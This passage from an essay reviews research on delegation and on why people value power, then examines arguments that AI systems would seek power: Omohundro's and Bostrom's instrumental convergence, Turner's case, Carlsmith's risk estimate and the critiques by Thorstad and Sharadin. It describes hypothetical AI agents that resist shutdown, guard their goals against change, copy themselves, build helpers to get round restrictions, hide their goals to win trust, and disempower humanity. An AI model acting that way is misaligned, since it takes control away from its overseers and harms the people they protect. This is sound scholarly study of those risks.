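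The boss should therefore delegate when interests agree closely enough, and with these numbers the cut-off is a little below 0.6. Aghion and colleagues find some support for this in evidence that firms decentralise more where people trust one another. A boss who already knows a lot from experience needs a subordinate's initiative less and should keep the decision. Daron Acemoglu and others used French and British firms to test a related idea, that an owner who can learn by watching similar firms has less need to rely on her managers. As they predicted, older firms delegated less, while firms in more varied industries and those closer to the technological frontier delegated more.

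There is also evidence from within a single organisation that authority affects effort. *Initiative, Incentives, and Soft Information* examines a financial institution that changed its hierarchy and gave some loan officers more authority. Those officers put more effort into gathering and using soft information, which is knowledge a superior cannot verify, such as an impression of a borrower's character. But theorists disagree about whether the need for effort always favours delegation. In Bester and Krähmer's model (*Delegation and Incentives*, 2007), this need makes the boss less likely to delegate, and she should never delegate if the subordinate has limited liability, which protects him from having to pay for losses.

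Formal authority can also leave a boss less informed, because her subordinates may withhold information. Suppose the subordinate in the first example has a tip that would make her investigation easier. He gets 0.5 when she chooses and 0.8 on average when she leaves the choice to him. He keeps the tip to himself because each percentage point it added to her chance of learning the payoffs would lower his expected payoff by 0.003. If he had formal authority, he would share the tip, because she could then help him when his own search failed and could never overrule him. When their interests agree closely, he loses less if his boss is well informed and may tell her more.

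### Real authority without the office

A boss who keeps formal authority may still lose control if she is too busy to use it. With more people to supervise, she has less time to investigate each proposal, so she accepts more of them and her subordinates have more reason to prepare good ones. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best size for a firm always leaves the boss somewhat overloaded, because of this effect on effort. She would hire fewer people if their effort didn't depend on how busy she was. She couldn't get the same result by keeping her time free and promising not to check proposals, because nobody would believe she would keep that promise when there was something worth checking.

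American appeals courts, which have formal authority to reverse the decisions of district courts, offer a test of overload. After September 11, 2001, the government sped up its handling of deportation cases, and tens of thousands of immigration appeals reached two of the federal appeals courts, raising their caseloads by more than 40%. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) found that these two courts began to reverse district judges less often in civil cases, which had nothing to do with immigration. The same thing had happened in one of the courts a few years earlier, when five of its thirteen seats were vacant.

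If overload makes courts more deferential, adding judges should lead to more reversals. Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, tested this on over 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeals courts. Each extra judgeship was associated with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the reversal rate, but the margin of error ranged from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 1.3. Howell could reproduce Huang's estimates with Huang's data but not with a different database of opinions. The evidence for an overload effect therefore still comes mainly from Huang's natural experiment, which is a good one because the courts had no part in causing the surge in cases.

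Urgency can also increase the subordinate's real authority. If a product will soon be obsolete, every week the boss spends checking the proposal is a week of lost sales, so she checks it briefly or not at all. Paying the subordinate a share of the profit can have the same effect, because he works harder to find a project and she has less reason to check up on him. Aghion and Tirole use this to explain why General Electric's head office in the 1980s mostly left its mature businesses alone, relying on budgets and bonuses, but was closely involved in high-tech businesses such as aircraft engines, where such rewards were harder to design.

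Having several superiors often helps a subordinate too, because each has less reason to check on him. If ten partners share the profit equally, each gains only a tenth of what a better decision would bring and may hope that another partner will do the checking. But ten people who each make a small effort may together find out more than one person working alone, so the effect depends on how quickly investigating gets harder as each person does more of it. When superiors want different things, a subordinate may be able to play them off against each other, but one of them may also veto his project.

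A boss may also let a subordinate's proposal through even though she knows of a project she would prefer. If she deals with many subordinates over time, overruling one would discourage the others from putting effort into their proposals, so she may want a reputation for stepping in only on important matters.

Advisers who have no right to decide may also gain real authority, but it is hard to tell how much they have. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve a drug, but is free to ignore the result. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that the agency's actions matched 262 of 298 votes (88%) between 2010 and 2021. In Barry's terms, the experts were decisive if they persuaded the agency, but lucky if they predicted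 what it was going to do anyway or if it set up the committees to favour the decisions it wanted.

The FDA did not always defer to its advisory committees. It approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that committees had voted against, though often years later, when new evidence may have appeared. It also approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, despite a nearly unanimous vote against it. The agency also usually decides whether to ask for advice, and it held 50 committee meetings in 2012 but 18 in 2021.

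### Authority that the boss can take back

Aghion and Tirole assume that a contract can give a subordinate formal authority that the boss cannot take back. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that this is impossible within a firm because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. The boss can promise not to interfere, but no court will enforce that promise. It has to be part of a relational contract, an understanding that both sides keep because they value their future dealings with each other.

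Suppose a boss would gain 10 by overruling a subordinate today. She has promised not to interfere, and in return he makes an extra effort worth 2 a month to her, which he will permanently stop making if she breaks the promise. If each month there is a 90% chance that they will still be working together the next month, her expected future gain from keeping the promise is 2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 18, so she keeps it. If the chance is only 80%, the expected future gain is 8, and she overrules him. A subordinate's informal authority is therefore weakest when a single decision has high stakes or when the relationship may soon end.

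Better information can help the boss make better decisions, but Baker and colleagues point out that it also changes her temptation to break her promise. She has little reason to reject a proposal she can't judge, but when she can judge it, she sees exactly what she loses by keeping her promise. A subordinate can therefore rely least on informal authority when the boss is well informed and wants something else, which is also when formal authority would be most valuable to the subordinate.

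The two theories differ less in practice, because taking authority back is often hard. Aghion and Tirole describe cases where a subordinate can act without permission and the boss can stop him only with difficulty, as when a legislature has to impeach a president to remove her. The boss then intervenes only if the stakes are high enough. Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont share the doubt about contracts, noting that American courts generally won't enforce agreements between people inside the same firm. But Aghion and colleagues list several things that can still make delegation last. A boss who hands over her information along with the decision can't easily take the information back, and a subordinate who feels cheated may do damage that she can't detect.

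Some people have stronger protection against being overruled. Tenure contracts give university professors academic freedom that courts will uphold. If a company sells a division, the company's boss loses the right to overrule the people who run it.

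## Is authority wanted for what it brings or for its own sake?

In Aghion and Tirole's model, formal authority is only a means to an end. If the boss and the subordinate always favoured the same project, neither would value the right to choose it. Real people may also want authority for its own sake. In 1998 the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham called off what would have been the largest merger in history because their top executives couldn't agree on who would decide what. The companies merged two years later, after SmithKline Beecham's chief executive had retired.

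Some people value authority only as a means to other goals, but others may value it for its own sake. Bertrand Russell illustrated the difference in 1938 with two politicians. One wants certain measures enacted and enters politics to achieve this. The other wants power and adopts whatever programme is most likely to get it. Both run for office, so we can't tell from their candidacies alone which one wants power for its own sake.

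### Paying to stay in charge

In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), an experiment based on Aghion and Tirole's theory, Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening tested whether people want authority for its own sake. Participants playing the boss often kept authority when they would have earned more by delegating it, even when the subordinate's interests were close to their own. But a boss might keep authority because she dislikes risk or expects the subordinate to be lazy, rather than because she enjoys being in charge.

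Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a way to rule out these explanations. In the first part of their experiment, either a boss or a subordinate has the right to choose between two projects. Whoever has that right also picks and pays for an effort level between 0 and 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds.

In one version, the boss gets 220 points if her favourite project succeeds, 190 if the subordinate's favourite succeeds, and 100 if the project fails. An effort of E costs E²/100 points. The boss can't see how much effort the subordinate has chosen, but she doesn't have to guess, because she names a minimum. If his effort is at least that high, he gets to decide; otherwise she does.

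A boss who cares only about her average earnings would choose an effort of 60, which leaves her with 136 points on average after costs. If the subordinate decides, she gets 100 points plus 0.9 for each unit of his effort, which also comes to 136 if his effort is 40. She should therefore require a minimum effort of 40 before letting him decide. If she sets the minimum at 50, she is treating an average of 145 points without the decision as no better than 136 with it, so she seems willing to give up 9 points to stay in charge.

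She might still have other reasons, such as a dislike of risk. In the second part, Bartling and colleagues therefore showed each boss the same two gambles as lotteries, without telling her where they came from. She named the smallest certain sum she would accept instead of each lottery, under rules that rewarded honest answers. The lotteries also included a payoff for another participant, in case she cared about the subordinate's earnings. If only the outcomes mattered to her, she should have valued both lotteries equally, because in the first part she had chosen the minimum that made her indifferent between them.

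The 69 people who played the boss, most of them students in Zurich, accepted lotteries that they themselves valued less in order to keep the decision. On average, they valued the lotteries from delegating 16.7% more than those from keeping control. This difference was positive for 83% of them and negative for 16%. The average difference was only 7.1% when Bartling and colleagues compared the lotteries' average payoffs instead of the bosses' own valuations, so we can be more confident that the bosses put a premium on control than about its size.

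They also tested whether people were overrating their influence over chance, but 91% of the bosses would pay nothing to roll the dice themselves rather than let the experimenter do it. The premium wasn't larger among people who particularly disliked losses, either. It roughly doubled when all payoffs doubled, which suggests it could matter in big decisions, although participants took home only about 75 Swiss francs on average.

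Authority is more useful when people's interests conflict, but the premium people placed on having it for its own sake was smallest in the versions of the experiment with the most conflict. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people are more comfortable making decisions that also benefit someone else. Whatever the reason, the bosses in the experiment did not seem to take special pleasure in imposing their will on a subordinate who wanted something different.

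### Control over oneself and power over others

The boss in this experiment who keeps the decision controls her own payoff, prevents the subordinate from controlling it, and controls the subordinate's payoff. She might be paying for any of these. Bartling and colleagues couldn't separate the pleasure of deciding from a dislike of being in a subordinate position.

Some researchers think people mainly want to be free from others. Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel (2016) concluded from a laboratory experiment that people value decision rights because they don't want others to interfere in their outcomes. Joris Lammers and colleagues (2016) reported a similar result from nine studies in *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* People wanted power more when they experienced it as autonomy, but not when they experienced it as influence over others. Gaining autonomy, unlike gaining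 influence, also reduced their desire for power. Someone with this motive would dislike being Pettit's slave even if the master were kind.

Adam Smith told his students in Glasgow in the 1760s that a democracy of slave owners would never abolish slavery, because the owners loved to dominate and would rather give orders than bargain with people they looked down on. An experiment to test whether people like power over others for its own sake has to remove the other reasons for wanting it.

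In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) did this with 1,800 people in Britain, Germany, Mexico, Poland, Portugal and the United States. Each person first made ten choices about how to pay two strangers. One option gave each stranger 2,000 points, worth about £1.67. The other option gave one stranger 3,000 points and the second stranger an amount that varied. Someone who preferred the equal split when this amount was 1,490 but the unequal split when it was 1,510 would be roughly indifferent at 1,500.

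The participant then saw the two options she had valued equally, now for two new strangers. She could choose for them or let another participant choose. Choosing sometimes cost her money and sometimes earned her a bonus. Her pay did not depend on which option the strangers got, and the choice was private, so it could not bring her status. If she wanted power only as a means to something else, she had no reason to pay for it here.

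Gomez-Martinez and Herz found a point of indifference for 1,514 people. Of these, 41.4% would pay to make the choice, 39.8% put no value on it, and 18.8% would pay to avoid it. Those who valued the choice would pay an average of 8.2% of their 2,000 points, or about 14 pence. The average for the whole group was 49.9 points, or 2.5%. Some people had chosen inconsistently in the first part, so they may still have cared which option the strangers got. But among the 1,005 who were fully consistent, the average was only slightly lower, at 43.9 points.

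This result doesn't contradict what Lammers and his colleagues concluded about people's main motive. They asked why people want powerful positions, which usually bring both independence and influence. Gomez-Martinez and Herz removed independence from the choice and found that many people would still pay a little for influence. Their experiment shows that this motive exists, but not how strong it is compared with others.

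In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) let 193 University of Arizona students decide how much power to buy over a partner. Each student and her partner started with $12.30 apiece, and the student could spend up to $2 of hers on the ability to change her partner's earnings. In one round, each dollar let her raise or lower those earnings by up to $2. In another game, she could buy the same power over her partner's points, which were worth nothing.

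Students often bought more power than they used, leaving an average of 24% unused in the game with real money. Gidseg later offered them a choice between the payoffs they had bought and $12.30 for each person. Most chose $12.30 each, so they had apparently enjoyed having the power more than they liked the result. They bought just as much power whether or not their partner would find out what they had done.

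Gidseg found that 28% of the students used power only to raise their partner's earnings and 10% used it only to lower them. Another 37% did both in different rounds, and the remaining 24% bought power once at most. The students who only helped their partners bought about as much power over worthless points as over money, so even generous people seemed to like power for its own sake. Those who only did harm bought much less power over points if they had played for money first, which suggests they partly wanted to see their partners lose money.

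Gidseg found very few students who disliked power, while almost a fifth of the people in Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment would pay to avoid it, probably because the two experiments were designed differently. Gidseg's students could avoid power by not buying any, so those who disliked it looked the same as those who didn't care. Gomez-Martinez and Herz sometimes offered people a bonus for choosing, so anyone who disliked power had to turn down money to avoid it. Gidseg's students may also have bought some power out of curiosity or boredom, since the game offered little else to do. She tested their understanding of the rules, which makes confusion unlikely but doesn't rule out boredom. The experiment in six countries is therefore a better guide to how common the taste for power is.

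Gomez-Martinez and Herz also found that people who would pay more for power cared less about equality between the two strangers. These people viewed army rule more favorably, as well as strong leaders who don't have to bother with parliament and elections. These are correlations, but they suggest that people who seek office for its own sake may use it differently from those who seek it as a means to something else.

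### What human ambition can tell us

Politicians, company founders and head teachers have very different goals, but many of them sought authority. Some may have sought it because they like being in control, and would have done so even if it didn't help with anything else they wanted. Their behavior is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that power is useful for almost any goal.

Suppose that 60% of people would seek promotion if power were useful for almost every goal. If it were not, and nobody enjoyed control for its own sake, perhaps only 10% would. A person who thinks both hypotheses equally likely and then meets someone seeking promotion should become 86% confident that power is useful for almost every goal (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1)). But if a taste for control would lead 40% to seek promotion even if power were not so useful, her confidence should rise only to 60% (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4)).

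People who like control are more likely to apply for jobs that offer it, so those in charge are an unrepresentative sample. We hear less about people who turned down a promotion because they could do what they wanted without it.

The experiments don't show that most ambition is a desire for control for its own sake. A person who would pay 14 pence to decide how much two strangers get may still run for parliament mainly to change the law. The desire for control may also have developed because it was useful to our ancestors, or to us as children. But that would be evidence about humans, who need food, safety and allies, and an agent with other needs might have less use for power.

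Whether people want power for its own sake or for what it brings matters for predictions about AI. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges the objection that agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for what it does, need not share human instincts for power. The claim that such agents would seek power as a means therefore needs an argument that doesn't rely on human ambition.

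### Could an AI system come to like power?

Alexander Turner, who posts online as turntrout, has also argued that training might give AI systems a desire for power for its own sake, in addition to any instrumental reasons they have to seek it. His argument has six premises:

1. People will set up AI systems to carry out tasks reliably and on their own.
2. This process will strengthen behaviour that reliably gets tasks done, and the behaviour will carry over to other situations.
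3. Many tasks involve gaining power.
4. The AI system will gain power to complete them.
5. Training will therefore reward it again and again for gaining power.
6. There is a decent chance that the parts of the system strengthened in this way will favour power for the system itself, and not just for the user's benefit.

He concludes that there is a decent chance that the system will seek power for itself when it can.

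An AI agent that runs experiments for a company might reserve extra computing time in case something goes wrong, then get a reward because the experiments finish on time. It might have reserved the time because the task could need it, or because it has come to favour having more computing time. It behaves the same way in both cases, so the reward would strengthen whichever motive it has. If it has the second motive, it may later hold on to computing time that no task needs, much as a person who began saving for old age can become unwilling to spend.

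The sixth premise is the hardest to establish because it concerns why the system acts, not just what it does. A system that gains power only when a user's task requires it would earn the same rewards. Turner's "decent chance" allows for this possibility, but his argument provides no way to estimate that chance.

In the discussion of the post, the pseudonymous writer gwern objected that he saw no difference between this danger and the usual instrumental one. Turner had predicted that AI agents would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that in unfamiliar situations they would seek power in ways that didn't seem to serve a larger plan. Gwern replied that both predictions already seemed true, and that a capable agent would behave this way for instrumental reasons. An agent that has to handle all kinds of tasks does well to keep some savings or buy a little extra computing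 power, even if it can't say what they are for. People buy insurance for the same reason, although they usually don't need it.

Gwern also questioned whether it means much to say that a part of a system wants power intrinsically. When someone reaches for a cup, her muscles contract automatically, but she still moves her arm as a means to an end. Every agent must have parts that simply act, so we couldn't tell what the whole agent wants by finding a part that always favours power. According to another participant, Turner replied that he meant the agent as a whole. Its parts would have no desires of their own, but together they would make it seek power without any further purpose.

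Another commenter took a middle position, suggesting that a system that has often succeeded by gaining power might seek too much of it out of habit, even for problems that don't require it.

Gwern is right that Turner's two predictions don't separate the explanations, but the distinction can still affect how an agent behaves. An agent that saves computing time only as insurance should stop once it has a reliable guarantee of all the time it will need. An agent that values computing time for its own sake would keep collecting it, and so might one that does it out of habit. Gomez-Martinez and Herz's method suggests a stricter test, which is to find two outcomes the agent is indifferent between and see whether it will give something up to make the choice itself.

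## Why is power thought useful for almost any goal, and will agents therefore pursue it?

An AI agent that doesn't value power for its own sake might still seek it because power helps it achieve other goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the reasons in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed them in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). They mean the power to do things, which an agent can use to pursue whatever it wants.

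In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, it would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word misleadingly suggests an urge, since most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

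Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. We therefore can't infer a machine's final goals from its intelligence, but Bostrom thinks we can still predict some of its behavior. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because these would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

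### Survival, fixed goals, self-improvement and resources

A chess-playing robot can't play once someone switches it off. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if it keeps operating, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value its own existence. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that such a system would have reason to toughen its body, store copies of its data in different places and guard against hackers. The agent loses this reason to survive if its work is finished or something else will continue it. For example, a program that can copy itself may have no reason to protect any one machine it runs on.

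An agent also has a reason to keep its final goals. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books and an arsonist who wants to change it so that it wants to burn them. The changed agent would use all its skill to destroy books, so the agent has reason to stop the arsonist. Bostrom considers keeping its goals more basic than survival for a software agent, since a copy is useful to the original only if it has the same goals.

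There are exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify the change, so that they trust it enough to make deals with it. People sometimes choose to have a child even though they don't particularly like children, knowing that they will come to love their own for its own sake.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler object in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Someone is irrational if she has a goal and fails to take the necessary means to it. But an agent that gives up the goal of playing chess no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. They may be right about what counts as irrational, but Omohundro's prediction requires only a robot that chooses actions by how much chess they will lead to. Such a robot would foresee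 that changing its goal would lead to fewer games, and would avoid the change. An agent that chose its actions in some other way might not avoid it.

Self-improvement helps because its benefits last. If a chess program finds a way to learn faster, it will do better in every later game. But a careless change to its own code might also alter its goals, so Omohundro expects it to study itself closely first. Bostrom adds that an agent with good expert advice may not need much intelligence or knowledge of its own, and that both take resources. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain.

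Finally, almost any project uses energy, matter, space and time. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligent machine that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to build defences or to run computers that worked out better plans. If it could build a probe that copied itself using materials in space, it would need to launch only one to collect these resources. But getting more resources isn't always worthwhile. Bostrom accepts that expansion may take more resources than it's worth to an agent without such technology, and that rivals may already have taken whatever is within reach.

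The chess robot could have a secure power supply, a fixed goal, better algorithms and a warehouse of computers without holding an office or having the right to decide anything. An office may bring resources, as when a minister controls a budget, but it also brings duties that would take time away from chess.

### From useful power to catastrophe

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built these ideas into a longer argument. It concerns AI systems with three features. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also understand what they could do by gaining power over people. Carlsmith argues for six claims about the period up to 2070:

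1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
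5. This power-seeking will grow until, taken together, it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each claim's probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true, so the chance that all six are true is the product of their probabilities. If each probability were 60%, that chance would be less than 5%. Carlsmith estimated it at about 5% in 2021 and raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later.

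Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth claims. If power helps with nearly every goal, it is hard to find a useful goal that gives a system no reason to seek power, and systems that end up with unintended goals are likely to seek it too. Carlsmith treats this as an empirical generalisation with possible exceptions. He imagines a system that is supposed to supply electricity to two towns but supplies only one during certain storms. The system is misaligned, meaning that problems with its objectives cause it to behave in unintended ways. But it isn't seeking power unless it does something like hack into other computers to plan its deliveries or stop engineers from taking back control of the grid.

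By the fifth claim, the argument also needs the systems to seek rivalrous power, which they can gain only if people lose some. As Bales pointed out, a reason to want power to do things is not enough for this. Carlsmith expects conflict because people would try to stop a system that was pursuing the wrong objectives, and the system would then have reason to prevent them. (He has since examined more closely when an AI system would do better by taking power than by cooperating.)

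One objection is that people are intelligent and make plans, yet most don't devote their lives to gaining power. Carlsmith replies that they would seek more of it if it were easier to get. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because they are so unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. An AI system with much greater abilities might find many kinds of power as easy to get as the cheque. The reply is persuasive about power that can be gained without hurting anyone, but many people who would collect the cheque would refuse to kill for it.

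### Wanting money without robbing banks

Thorstad argues that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to run together three claims:

1. Power would help to achieve many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. Many intelligent agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom moves in a single sentence from the claim that power is useful to the claim that agents will pursue it. This step can fail, as when Thorstad refuses to rob a bank even though the money would be useful to him. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know everything it values and how much, as well as what would be useful to it.

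Thorstad does pursue money in other ways, such as through his monthly pay. This makes his example even better at showing the difference between pursuing power and pursuing it catastrophically. Nearly everyone seeks some money, but few people rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people expect to fail, but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

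The same reasoning applies to an AI system that maximises expected utility. Suppose a system assigns a value of 100 to curing a disease, and has a 60% chance of finding the cure with the laboratories its owners gave it. If it seized every laboratory in the world, its chance would rise to 90%, an expected gain of 30 in value. If it also assigns a value of −50 to the harm the seizure would do to people, it will not seize them, even though they would help it find the cure.

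### Would misaligned goals make the difference?

The system would seize the laboratories if it assigned only −10 to the harm. Thorstad calls this "catastrophic underweighting". It would also seize them if it kept the −50 but valued the cure at 1,000, because the expected gain would then be 300. He calls this "rapid swamping". Many people who worry about AI expect something like this. They argue that developers will soon build and use many misaligned systems, and that such systems would pursue enough power to disempower humanity.

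Thorstad points out that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that values people drinking green tea slightly more than it should is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. Developers will very likely make some small errors of this kind, but the argument depends on them making very large ones. Its defenders give three reasons to expect this.

First, developers may reward the wrong thing. They can't write down everything they care about, so they train systems on a simpler measure. One simulated agent was supposed to water tomatoes but was rewarded for having few dry ones in view, so it put a bucket over its head to block its view. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a much more capable system that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives tumours to every living person so that it can test more drugs at once.

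Even a well-chosen reward may produce a goal that generalises wrongly. An agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them desires for things like sex and status. People now use birth control to satisfy some of those desires without passing on their genes.

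Developers might also fail to notice such goals. The internal workings of AI systems are hard to interpret, and a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have good reason not to say so.

Thorstad doubts that any of this would produce errors large enough to cause a catastrophe. He thinks Russell's example assumes a machine that takes instructions literally, whereas language models already understand a good deal about morality and about what people mean. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it answered that it would not, and that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. It also rejected collecting keys while ignoring the chests. Thorstad expects goals to generalise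 better as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations, and he notes that many of the worrying examples come from very simple systems.

GPT-4o, released in 2024, is now an old model. Thorstad himself called it far from the best, and his point was that even a mediocre model could identify what was wrong with the plan. The kind of evidence he collected is a bigger problem than the model's age. A system that shared human values would refuse to give everyone tumours, but so would a system that had other goals and was trying to gain people's trust, so we can't use the refusal to tell them apart.

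Carlsmith had already distinguished understanding a goal from pursuing it. Suppose developers train an agent to get bananas in a world full of people. It may learn exactly what people mean by good behaviour, and behave well whenever they reward it with bananas, while caring only about the bananas. Thorstad's conversations show that GPT-4o could recognise a bad plan when he described one, but they are much weaker evidence that a more capable agent would avoid such plans when acting on its own. Researchers can learn more by testing what agents do when they have a chance to gain power.

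Defenders can also say that the modest scale of past failures shouldn't reassure us, because simple systems have never had the chance to cause a catastrophe. This is fair, but they still have no example of what they predict.

There is a better reply to Thorstad's claim that the argument requires many agents to pursue power catastrophically. Carlsmith's wording requires only that some systems seek power and that the combined effect is catastrophic. One badly misaligned system might be enough if it were capable enough and ran in many copies. Or thousands of systems might each take a little more control than they should, without any of them aiming to rule the world. Thorstad could still reasonably ask why anyone should expect even this, but it is a less demanding prediction than the one he attacks.

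Training might also prevent power-seeking without giving a system perfect values. Carlsmith notes that people rarely even consider murder as a way to achieve their aims. Developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they can see, which might teach AI systems a similar habit of never considering such plans. He is hopeful about this but suspects it would be hard to achieve. People lose little by ignoring murder because it rarely serves their aims, whereas an AI system with the wrong objectives would have to keep ignoring plans it could recognise as useful.

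Neither side has shown how severe misalignment is likely to be. Thorstad is right that examples of agents chasing keys don't establish that future systems will care too little about humanity, but he offers little evidence that they will care enough. He suggests that theorists turned to mathematical proofs of power-seeking because informal arguments like this one had failed to persuade people.

### An AI with modest aims

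Developers might try to avoid the problem by giving a system a goal it can finish. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it checks. It can then check again and gather more resources for further checks. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility will keep checking as long as it has nothing better to do.

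A natural objection is that nobody would want such a machine. A paperclip company wants to earn a profit, and it would lose money on endless checking. Developers could therefore make the agent "lazy", so that it dislikes effort and stops when the job is almost certainly done.

Suppose the agent values success at 1 and begins 99% sure of it, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.009 to its expected utility, the second adds 0.0009 and the third would add 0.00009. If the effort of each check lowers its utility by 0.0005, it will check twice and stop, for a net gain of 0.0089.

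But a lazy agent may find it easier to start a copy of itself without the dislike of effort and let the copy do the checking. The copy would keep checking and eventually remove almost all the remaining doubt, which is worth nearly 0.01. The lazy agent would prefer this if starting the copy took less than about 0.0011 of effort, or a little more than two checks' worth. It would then have created the kind of agent its designers wanted to avoid.

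The designers could respond by making the agent dislike effort by any system it creates, as well as its own. Omohundro is pessimistic about restrictions of this sort because he thinks a capable system would look for ways around them. If designers made a system feel sick at the thought of changing its own code, he says, it might build other agents to run the improved code instead.

An agent may look for ways around a restriction that stands between it and what it wants, but not one that is part of what it wants. A person on a diet may look for ways around the rules if she only wants to please her doctor, but a vegetarian who objects to killing animals doesn't look for someone else to kill them for her. Similarly, an agent that wanted little effort spent on paperclips by anyone would have no reason to build a tireless helper. Modest aims could therefore work in principle, but developers would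 have to instil them reliably, which is again the problem of getting a system to have the goals they intend.

Carlsmith sees giving AI agents short-term goals as a promising way to limit power-seeking. Many ways of gaining power take time to become useful, so an agent that cares only about the next hour has less reason to try them, although a very capable agent could do a lot of harm in an hour. He expects people to want agents with longer-term goals anyway, because they will want to automate long tasks such as running factories and managing scientific experiments.

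### More useful than what?

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin challenges this, at least for amounts of power large enough to threaten people. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin 2024) examines what it means for an action to promote a goal. Bostrom writes of raising the chance that the goal will be achieved, but he doesn't say what to compare that chance with.

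Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some particular alternative. Suppose we instead always compared the chance of success with the chance if the agent does nothing. A man has applied for a job and is certain to get it unless he annoys the university by contacting it again. Doing nothing is clearly the way to get the job, yet it can't give him a better chance than doing nothing. Sharadin finds similar trouble with other baselines. If we name the alternative, we can say that doing nothing rather than telephoning the university promotes the man's goal.

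A claim that an action helps with almost any goal can sound alarming but be harmless if it only compares the action with a worse one. For almost any goal a man named Brett might have, he is more likely to achieve it if he cooks and eats people than if he eats poison. This is no reason to fear Brett, because he can eat other food.

Sharadin says the same about the claim that AI agents have reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. If the alternative is having no resources, the claim is true for almost any goal. But that is dangerous only if agents have to choose between extreme wealth and nothing, and we could spare them that choice by guaranteeing them a basic income. If the alternative is having a moderate amount, the claim would be dangerous in many situations if it were true, but it is false for many goals. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is just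 as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to belong to the middle class would fail by becoming a billionaire.

Sharadin also considers a different account, on which an action promotes a goal if it brings the world closer to matching that goal. An agent that wants to count every grain of sand on a beach is closer to its goal after counting 99% of them than after counting half. He argues that this account doesn't support Bostrom's conclusion either.

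Bostrom could answer that the paperclip maker also seemed to need very little, yet could always use more resources to become slightly more certain of success. This works for an agent with plenty of time and nothing else to do, but not for the person buying gum, who would miss her chance if she stopped to make a million dollars first. An agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible will always do better with an enormous number of computers than with a moderate number. Whether extreme resources are better than moderate ones therefore depends on whether the goal has a limit, how soon it must be achieved and how easily the agent can get more resources.

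Sharadin says that nobody has given a good reason to believe that advanced AI systems will mostly have goals that need extreme resources. He adds that anyone who relies on this claim has given up Bostrom's original aim of predicting what agents will do without knowing what they want. He also suspects that any reasons agents have to acquire extreme resources will usually be weak, so other reasons could easily outweigh them.

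Carlsmith can give up that ambition because he has a view about which goals AI systems will have. He expects companies to want systems that carry out long and demanding tasks, and a system that runs a business can nearly always use more money or computing power. But his case then depends on how training shapes a system's goals, and on whether those goals include enough concern for people to restrain it. Tarsney also finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but warns that we may not be able to use it to predict much about an agent unless we know something about what the agent wants.

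## What do the theorems about reward-maximising agents prove?

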